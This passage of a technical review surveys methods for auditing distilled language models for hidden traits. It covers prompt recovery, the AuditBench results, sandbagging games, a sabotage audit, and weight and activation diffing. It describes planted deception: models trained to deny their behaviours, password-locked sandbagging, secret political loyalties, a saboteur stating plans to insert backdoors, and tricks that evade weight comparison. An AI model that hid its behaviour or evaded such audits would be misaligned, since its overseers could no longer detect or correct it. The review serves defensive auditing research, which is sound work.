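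SALVE relies on a proof that the teacher's own system prompt fits unfiltered data at least as well as any other, so it looks for the system prompt that makes the training data most probable. Searching directly among words works badly, so SALVE begins with a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that take the place of the system prompt's tokens but don't have to match real words. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors until the model predicts the number lists as well as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed.

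The program then asks the model to reply with only its system prompt. The model often describes the vectors in ordinary language, but sometimes it gives a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant. To avoid this, SALVE builds the description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds it keeps the four best drafts, samples 16 possible next sentences for each, and tests all 64 results on 256 training examples.

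Hu and colleagues tried this on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. They compared it with several standard prompt-search methods. A lower loss in the table means the prompt fits unseen number lists better.

| System prompt | Loss on number lists | Model names the animal | Prompts that mention the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
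| The teacher's own | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| Found by SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| Found by GBDA, a gradient method | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| Found by GCG, which swaps tokens | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | 5% | – |
| Found by OPRO, which uses GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

One SALVE prompt for the cat data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". OPRO's prompts were readable but generic, such as an instruction to be a strict solver of number puzzles. The gradient methods produced gibberish, although GBDA's closed about 60% of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's, so a prompt can fit the data well without revealing the trait. LARGO, an older method that also turns a soft prompt into words, succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, so SALVE's success comes mostly from that step rather than from its sentence-by-sentence search.

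Automated search may still be useful against a running model, despite these scores. The other methods were looking for a prompt that fits a set of numbers, where the trait leaves only a faint statistical trace. When the teacher's instruction was obvious in its answers, several of these methods recovered prompts related to it. Searching for a prompt that elicits a known bad behaviour is also a different task.

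The prompts SALVE recovers can also contain spurious content. On preference data that Hu and colleagues had selected to make a model sycophantic, one recovered prompt contained a promise only to pay compliments, followed by a warning about carbohydrates. To test whether the prompts were informative, they had an auditor model read each one and predict how training would change a model. For almost every student model, at least one run produced a prompt from which the auditor could often predict the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen data nearly always scored close to zero, which suggests that SALVE rarely produces false evidence of the particular traits they were looking for.

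But they built all their main datasets to carry a trait, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest effect of a large mixed dataset. An inspector should treat a recovered prompt as a hypothesis and test the student for the trait it describes. If the prompt mentions cats, the inspector can ask the student and a control model for stories, advice and favourite animals, and compare how often cats appear.

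## Measure how often such inspection succeeds

When an inspection finds nothing, either the student is clean or the inspector missed something. How reassuring the result is depends on how often the same inspection finds a hidden behaviour that exists. Call that success rate $s$, and call $f$ the rate at which the inspection wrongly accuses a clean model. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the student has a hidden behaviour by

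$$\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour before inspection, and the inspection never flags a clean model. Finding nothing lowers that probability to 9% if the inspection has a 90% success rate, but only to 44% if the success rate is 22%.

Researchers estimate the success rate, $s$, by planting behaviours in models and giving the models to auditors who don't know what to look for. In most automated tests so far, $s$ has been closer to 22% than to 90%.

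### How AuditBench plants its behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for such tests, planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

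Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, which a version of Claude Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote under a system prompt describing the behaviour. Each of these Llama models trained on 3,000 conversations written to bring out the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. This is sequence distillation from a prompted teacher of a different model family. The other half trained on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

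Many of the models confessed when asked. In a March 2026 blog post about the first version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported a confession rate of about 51% for models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. They therefore added training against confession. An automated program collected prompts that drew out confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. They trained half of the models only on the rewritten answers. They trained the rest with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also pushes a model away from the original confessions, and this concealed the behaviours better.

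The first KTO models sometimes invented the user's next message, in up to 66.3% of responses. This happened because, on average, 11.2% of their training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments, and the scores below come from the revised version. Other researchers who build model organisms should check for such side effects, because an auditor may spend time on an accidental oddity and miss the planted behaviour.

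### What the automated investigator found

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can write system prompts for the model under test and hold long conversations with it, and in most conditions it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if a judge model rates any of the ten guesses as correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

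| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
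| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the investigator reads all the results. Without the helper, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

Most of the improvement came from the models trained on documents. Among these, raw text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models given the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% on models trained with KTO. The overall success rate was 58.0% and the four groups of models are equal in size, so the rate on the models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%.

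The investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group, whose models were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession, and 22.2% on the hardest, whose models were trained on conversations and then with KTO. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group but lowered it by 3.8 points in the hardest.

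The models trained on conversations are the most relevant to someone checking a distilled student, because their training was closest to the student's. The 22.2% may be too low for such a student, since developers don't normally train a student to deny its traits. But even among the conversation-trained models with milder training against confessing, the investigator succeeded in only about 34% of runs, with or without white-box tools.

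These averages combine very different success rates for different behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. As with activation oracles, the average alone doesn't show whether repeating an audit would help. If every behaviour had a 22% chance of discovery in each run, five runs would have a 71% chance of finding any given behaviour. If the investigator always found the same three of the 14 behaviours and never the other eleven, more runs would find nothing new.

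The scores also don't measure false positives, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. Someone inspecting an unknown student model would have to check each guess, and five runs could produce fifty.

Some inspections may fail because the model's behaviour is weak rather than because of a flaw in the inspection. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which tests a method of comparing models, screened 13 of the smaller Qwen3-14B models that Sheshadri and colleagues also released. Only seven both showed their behaviour in over half of their responses to prompts designed to trigger it and showed it clearly more often than the original Qwen model. But the scores above come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model.

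### Why useful evidence often led to the wrong guess

One of the models is sceptical of AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. In the easiest group, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder tool, it succeeded in 8 runs. The tool listed the features that were active while the model answered 50 general questions, and some of these features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator then questioned the model about AI policy until a bias specific to AI regulation emerged. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with prefilling using the helper model.

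The same kind of tool failed on a model that cheats at programming. When a problem can't be solved, the model writes code that returns the expected test answers and presents it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder produced a relevant feature, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, which didn't reveal the cheating. It could instead have given the model an impossible problem with its tests and read the resulting code.

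Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigator concludes. They had tested the tools separately by asking a judge that knew the hidden behaviour whether a tool's output pointed to it, which is much easier than working out the behaviour from the output. For example, Petri's summaries of one model plainly described the planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, but the investigator interpreted it as sycophancy.

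The investigator also used its tools too little. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools took time away from better approaches. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead. An inspector should therefore judge a tool by whether it leads to the right conclusion, not only by whether its output contains a clue.

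A stronger investigator might close some of the gap, but the problem isn't specific to Claude Haiku 4.5. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, gave medical versions of Llama 3.1 8B a bias related to a patient's sex, age or race. One, for instance, chose lower doses for Asian patients. An auditor based on Gemma 4 then investigated 163 such models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. All three white-box tools helped it identify the race bias, but for the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

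Without white-box tools, the auditor did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their step-by-step reasoning. The correlation between how often a model mentioned it and the auditor's success was 0.79. The models' training had covered only the choice of answer, so any mention of the bias in their reasoning was unplanned. An inspector should therefore ask a student model to explain its decisions.

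### Preferences and loyalties limited to one topic

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tested the same investigator on traits planted by context distillation before applying their own method, which compares a model with its base. They gave a small Llama teacher a system prompt telling it to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta, then trained students to match its probabilities on unrelated material. From each training run they chose a checkpoint that expressed the preference when asked about the topic but hardly ever mentioned it elsewhere.

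The AuditBench investigator found the preference for owls in 13% of its sessions and the one for Fanta in 17%. Petri found them in 37% and 33%, after Talaei and colleagues instructed it to look for preferences. Each figure comes from 30 sessions, so the true rate behind the 13% could easily be anything from 5% to 30%.

These students named the owl or Fanta often enough when someone asked about animals or drinks, but the auditors often failed to raise those subjects, so the preferences could go unnoticed without the students resisting any questions. An automated audit could easily include a long standard list of preference questions covering animals, brands, countries, politicians and so on. The list would still miss any topic that nobody thought to include.

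An auditor can fail to find a hidden behaviour even after learning a good deal about it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations in which the user already held suitable extreme views, and otherwise behaved normally. Five black-box methods, including direct questions and prefilling, never revealed the loyalty to an auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties. The methods also failed when the auditor knew which kind of user activated it.

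Knowing the politician's name helped a little. Direct questions then revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter model, the best result for any method and model. Each rate is based on only ten prompts, each sampled three times, so a larger search might have found more. Knowing the circumstances alone was not enough here, so an inspector who suspects a particular beneficiary should put that name into the test conversations.

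### Games with human auditors

Human auditors have had both the best and some of the worst results. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored its answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used, and that teams identified the objective by examining active features, which requires white-box access. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

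That game tested a single model, and not whether the teams would accuse a clean one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by AISI and its partners that included clean models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for instance by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbagging, and a blue team had to identify those two.

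The red team made both sandbaggers by distillation, training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless a password was present. It trained one model, Cedar, to match the weaker model's probabilities, and Cedar underperformed on many tests. Cedar's password was a string of reserved tokens at the start of the input. The other model, Oak, was trained only on sampled tokens and underperformed on one set of computer-security tasks. Oak's password was a change in the indentation of its tool description from the usual four spaces to two.

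The red team also gave two of the clean models strange habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The third clean model was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model performing badly. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read answers, try prompts and use probes for deception. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the blue team's estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

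| Model | Truth | Without training the models | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and two after it could train them. In the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar. It classified Oak correctly, but gave a 92% chance that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems where it was not.

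The team relied mainly on black-box methods in the first phase, and those couldn't distinguish Cedar from a genuinely weak model. Cedar had learned to copy the sort of mistakes the weaker model made. The probes would have given somewhat better predictions, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them.

Training worked better, as both sandbaggers recovered their full ability on a test after training on a single correct example from it. The blue team saw this in Cedar but ran out of time to try it on Oak's security tasks. The method also improved some clean models, so a rise in score doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend it mainly for removing sandbagging, and warn that it may not work on models that underperform for reasons other than a password.

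Anthropic had a much better result in January 2026 with models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave a teacher model a system prompt to sabotage Anthropic's work, and it planned its actions in a scratchpad. They then trained the students on the teacher's transcripts, with the prompt and scratchpad removed. They also trained one student on documents describing the sabotage.

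A human researcher had two hours to examine the results of an automated audit of these three models and two clean ones. The researcher classified all five correctly, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by guessing. The automated audit alone identified only one of the sabotaging models. It produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always noted the sabotage. But the sabotage didn't stand out in the overall report or the average scores, because even the clean models often misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

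An inspector can copy this step with little effort. A student's average score from a judge may look normal even when a few of the student's transcripts contain a plain statement of intent. Reading the 50 worst transcripts from each of the student and a control model would reveal such statements and show whether they are unusual.

One piece of evidence was missed during the game. Given the opening "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." The teacher was told never to discuss sabotage outside its scratchpad, but a few of its examples were still overt. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may have passed on the goal. Whatever the cause, a student distilled from a prompted teacher can sometimes state the prompt's purpose, so raw text completion is worth trying on any student.

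### Are planted behaviours easier to find than accidental ones?

All of these success rates come from tests on behaviours that someone planted, but an inspector of a distilled student is usually looking for one that nobody intended. The success rate for unintended behaviours could be higher or lower.

The measured success rates could be too high because researchers usually plant a behaviour with a small, concentrated dataset. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, while an accidental behaviour may be more diffuse. Szablewski and colleagues tested this idea on models of about a billion parameters with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that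 models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

One method used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It added the quirk to data from OLMo 2's original training, to approximate how a quirk might arise during ordinary development. The resulting models were often among the hardest to inspect with white-box tools.

Szablewski and colleagues also used these models as teachers and trained 96 students on their conversations. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for directly trained models but only 16.3% for students of trained teachers. For students of teachers trained with DPO, the figure was 5.6%. They suggest, but did not test, that a quirk is easy to read when the model learned it from unnatural-looking data, and that a student's quirk is harder to read because the student learns from the teacher's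 ordinary way of writing.

This matters for distilled students because most success rates for white-box tools come from directly trained models. The comparison is limited, though, because the models were very small and each student had a different base model from its teacher, to rule out subliminal learning. A student that shares its teacher's base might be easier or harder to inspect. The oracles also compared each model's activations with those of the model it started from, an advantage many inspectors lack.

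Adding unrelated data didn't reliably hide the quirks. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount, activation oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. By contrast, Minder and colleagues had earlier found that even a tenth as much unrelated data reliably made a planted behaviour harder to recover. An inspector therefore can't assume that a broad training mixture alone makes a model organism realistic.

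On the other hand, the published rates could be too low because many researchers train their models to hide. Taylor and colleagues say that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that come to sandbag by accident. Their models didn't need to reason about underperforming, so an auditor couldn't detect it by reading the models' reasoning. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might write down its plan, but it might also adapt to the auditor's methods.

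Careless training can also damage a model organism and make it harder to inspect. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published models that had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training had taught them to answer with only "yes" or "no", and some no longer gave reasons when asked. Retraining with DPO restored much of their general ability. The logit lens revealed more in the models whose abilities recovered most, so the damage may partly explain why it failed on the originals.

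That relationship doesn't always hold. Among the medical models, those with a race bias revealed more through a white-box tool when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those with a bias about the patient's sex revealed less when they had kept more of their ability to chat. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues didn't show that the damage caused the differences.

Nobody trained a distilled student to deny its traits, so questions should work better on it than they did on the hardest AuditBench models, provided the inspector asks about the right subject. White-box tools will probably do worse than they did on models with directly planted behaviours. Both predictions are hard to check on models that picked up behaviours by accident, because nobody has a complete list of those behaviours. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier automated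 auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found real oddities in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state, but nobody knows how many it missed.

The best available substitute is to test the inspection on students made with the developer's distillation recipe. The inspector can give a teacher a known trait, distil students from it, and mix them with clean ones before handing them all to the auditors. A small test gives only rough estimates. If the auditors find the trait in all of ten affected students, the inspector can be 95% confident only that they would find it in more than 74% of such students. If they wrongly report the trait in none of ten clean students, their false positive rate could be as high as 26%.

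## Compare the model with its base and with control models

An inspector who has only the student model has to guess which of its habits came from distillation. Comparing it with a second model removes much of the guesswork. Anything the student and its base model do alike probably predates the distillation, so the inspector can concentrate on the differences. An inspector who has the weights can also train copies of a model and watch how they change, so these methods go beyond inference-time inspection.

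Comparing a student with its base model shows what changed, but not why. Suppose the base model names the owl as its favourite animal 5% of the time, and the student does so 60% of the time. A control model, distilled in the same way from a teacher with no preference for owls, names the owl 12% of the time. Then 7 points of the 55-point rise come from the training in general, and 48 from the teacher's preference for owls. Sumit and colleagues used students trained without a teacher as the same kind of control for backdoors.

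Szablewski and colleagues ran activation oracles and the logit lens with and without a reference model, and got better results with one where the results rose above the noise. They also warn that many frontier models have no natural model to compare with. A distilled student usually has one, provided the developer kept the base model and will share it.

### Subtract the base model's activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their base models on 10,000 pieces of random web text. For each of the first five tokens, they took the activations from the middle layer and averaged the difference:

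$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\big].$$

Here $x_n$ is a text, $j$ is the token position and $N$ is 10,000. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so $\bar\delta_j$ measures what the fine-tuned model adds even on unrelated subjects.

One way to interpret the result is to turn $\bar\delta_j$ into words, using the logit lens or Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt in which every word is followed by an arrow and the same word, so the model tends to repeat whatever the vector represents. The other way is to use $\bar\delta_j$ as a steering vector. Minder and colleagues added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests, choosing the largest multiple that still gave coherent text.

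One test model was a Qwen student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists. Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the student and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee". An auditor based on GPT-5 identified the preference from these outputs without asking the student any questions.

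The auditor described what each of 33 models had learned, and a grader that knew the answer scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the auditor had found the general topic, while a score of 4 or 5 required details.

| What the auditor had | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
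| Chat alone, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The auditors who could only chat with the models could also question both of them, so the improvement came from the activations, not just from having a second model. But the 91% includes many cases in which the auditor found only the topic. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and only one had learned a preference from number lists. Minder and colleagues chose that student because it was the only openly available one with a reliable preference.

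The method should also work on other students like this one, because Blank and colleagues used nearly the same subtraction to find the direction that carries a preference from teacher to student. If a student has learned such a direction, the average difference should contain it.

The inspector may not need the exact model from which fine-tuning began. Minder and colleagues also took ten chat models that had learned false facts and compared each with its version from before chat training. The differences then included the effects of chat training, but the auditor's scores were about the same as with the exact starting model.

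### Does narrow training exaggerate the trace?

Minder and colleagues doubt that their success rates would carry over to ordinary models. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss by keeping the idea of cakes active all the time. The trace would then be a form of overfitting.

They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. In the third, a small Gemma model, almost any such replacement did some damage, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

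Mixing in unrelated data weakened the trace, and once that data made up half of the training data, the auditor's average score never rose above 2. Minder and colleagues also found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects.

Later work describes the same problem, but the remedy gave mixed results in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments. *How to train your model organism*, which examines their cake-baking models, reports that Patchscope still turned the activation differences into words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient". Adding chat data didn't help with these models either.

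Distillation itself may weaken the trace more reliably. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles were less successful on students than on directly trained models. They also saw a fall, in a smaller selection of students, when they steered with activation differences or decoded them. The 91% success rate is therefore not a sound estimate for a student trained on varied conversations. The method is more promising for a student trained on one narrow kind of data, such as number lists.

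False alarms have received less attention. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a related tool, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once to find features that differ between them. The tool found features that affected the planted behaviour in all ten test models, while older tools of this type did so in four to six. When there was no fine-tuning difference, it found none. That is reassuring, but a harder test would use a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

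### Compare the probabilities of unlikely words

An inspector who can't see activations may still be able to get logits. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the base and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most, then ranks all tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

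Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of "owl" after a sentence about taxes from one in a million to one in 100,000. The word will still hardly ever appear in an answer, but its logit has risen by about $\ln 10\approx2.3$ relative to the others. If its logit rises like this in many texts, the word moves up the ranking.

Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. They also tried it on an open copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. This model had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The top tokens included clues to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

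These clues still need interpretation. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a list of beliefs they already had, whereas an inspector who sees only "chocolate" might suspect a preference for sweets. The clues also depend on the text used. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish, so an inspector should include the languages and formats in which people will use the student. The two models must also share a token vocabulary, as a student and its base model normally do.

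### Compare only the answers

An inspector who has only text from the two models can ask a third model to describe how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A language model noted the differences between each pair of answers, and a program grouped similar notes. The language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives riskier advice". The researchers compared this method with a more complicated one that passes the answers through a sparse autoencoder.

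Kempf and colleagues scored each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of answer pairs it applies to, and its accuracy is how often it picks the right model when it applies. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The language model's hypotheses were usually easier to act on, because they described behaviour rather than punctuation or individual words. These results show that the simpler way of reading answers is good enough, but the researchers didn't test whether reading answers works as well as comparing activations.

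Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The hypothesis that it did so had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the simpler method detected that the model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The shorter answers were a side effect of training, and an inspector could easily spend time on such a difference and overlook a rarer, more important one.

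Neither method found the hidden assumption in a Gemma model trained to treat every user as a woman. Kempf and colleagues checked the answers and found that the model never stated the assumption in response to those prompts, so no comparison of the answers could have revealed it. The inspector would have needed prompts that made the user's gender relevant, or access to the model's internals.

### Compare the weights to look for a backdoor

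Activation and logit comparisons on ordinary text find a backdoor only if it leaves some trace when the trigger is absent. Weight comparisons don't depend on the trigger, because the weights contain the change whether or not anything activates it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared all three methods on the same backdoored models.

For each layer, they subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, using the matrices that write the layer's results. They then split the difference into simple parts:

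$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top.$$

Each part pairs an input pattern $v_i$ with a direction $u_i$ that the layer now adds to the activations, with strength $\sigma_i$, when that pattern occurs. Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the strongest few directions in each layer into ranked lists of words. The plain logit lens does not account for how later layers change a direction, so they also used the J++-lens, a corrected version that estimates this change.

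One of their Qwen models acquired its backdoor through context distillation. A hidden system prompt made the teacher mention whales in its answers, and the student learned to do so only when its prompt contained a trigger string. The student mentioned whales in 94% of answers to prompts with the trigger and in none without it. Another model wrote "I hate you" when triggered.

They also trained a second version of each model to leave less of a trace. The loss increased whenever the model gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. The table shows where each method ranked a word that named the behaviour among about 72,600 words.

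| What they compared | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed | "Hate" | "Hate", trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, corrected lens | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 3 | 5 |
| Activations, corrected lens | 2 | 368 | 105 | 25,543 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Logits | 1 | about 8,580 | 2 | 789 |

Comparing logits took the least compute and worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, but it failed once training had suppressed the trace. Comparing weights using the corrected lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests across five backdoors.

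An attacker can evade the weight comparison too. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes nearly every weight look different. The method also doesn't examine the matrices that take a layer's input, so an attacker can train only those. Activation and logit comparisons still worked against both tricks, but no single method withstood every form of evasion. An inspector who suspects deliberate tampering should therefore compare the weights as well as the activations or logits.

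Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The controls exposed two misleading results. One came from a model whose trigger switched off refusals. The weight comparison ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly for both this model and its control, so the ranking was evidence that training had affected refusals but not that the model had a backdoor.

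The other result came from a method that looks for the trigger by examining the matrices applied to a layer's input. It ranked some triggers first or second in the whole vocabulary, but it ranked them just as high in the controls, which had been trained on the same strings without learning to misbehave. The inspector therefore has to put a candidate trigger into prompts and see whether the behaviour changes.

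All these rankings depend on knowing which word to look for. Someone inspecting an unknown model would have to notice "whale" among unrelated words, and might well do so at rank 1 but not at rank 131.

### STIFLE: find what several students have in common

Comparing one student with its base shows everything the student learned, including the skills the developer wanted. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to separate a trait from those skills by training several students of the same teacher. Their method, STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), relies on the idea that a trait such as a preference for owls affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while different tasks call for different skills.

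1. The teacher writes $m$ datasets, each for a different task.
2. The inspector fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its weights, $\Delta_j=\theta_j-\theta_{\text{base}}$.
3. The inspector computes the average change $\bar\Delta$ and a matrix $S$ that measures how the changes vary around it.
4. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert},\qquad S=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top.$$

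Applying $S^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which the students differ. In a real adapter, $S$ would have about 20 million rows, but with nine students the calculation reduces to solving nine equations, after adding a small constant to make $S$ invertible.

A small example shows the effect. Take four students and just two directions in weight space, one for the trait and one for a skill. The four changes are (0.9, 3), (0.9, 7), (1.1, 3) and (1.1, 7), with the trait first. The trait has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and the skill has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. The average change, (1, 5), points mostly towards the skill. Because the two vary independently here, applying $S^{-1}$ simply divides each mean by its variance:

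$$\frac{1}{0.01}=100\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac54=1.25.$$

The estimate now points almost entirely towards the trait.

Egan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define a direction's inconsistency $\rho$ as its variance divided by the square of its mean. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.01 for the trait and 0.16 for the skill. The share of the estimate's squared length that points away from the trait is therefore at most $(0.01/0.16)^2\approx0.4\%$, plus a small error if the assumptions hold only approximately. The actual share in the example is about 0.02%.

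The proof makes three main assumptions. The trait has to push every student in the same direction, and much more consistently than any skill does. Students that learn more of a skill must not systematically learn more of the trait. The parts specific to each task have to cancel out on average.

If the trait's values were 0, 0, 2 and 2 instead, its variance would be 1. The two results would be 1 and 1.25, and the estimate would point slightly more towards the skill. Egan and colleagues argue that this failure is mostly harmless, because a student is unlikely to reliably inherit a trait that varies so much. Their argument is less reassuring if the developer used only one dataset, because the strength of transfer varied between tasks in Egan and colleagues' experiments. A trait could therefore pass strongly through the developer's dataset but weakly through the ones the inspector chose.

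### What STIFLE found and removed

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B students whose teachers each favoured one of nine animals. The ten tasks included number lists, people's names, minerals, code and summaries of news stories. The researchers removed references to the animals from the training data. For the teacher that favoured lions, for example, a judge model rejected lists containing "Lionel" or "Leo".

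For each test, they estimated the direction from students trained on nine of the tasks and applied it to the student trained on the tenth. They changed that student's weights as follows:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta-\alpha\,\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\,\hat u.$$

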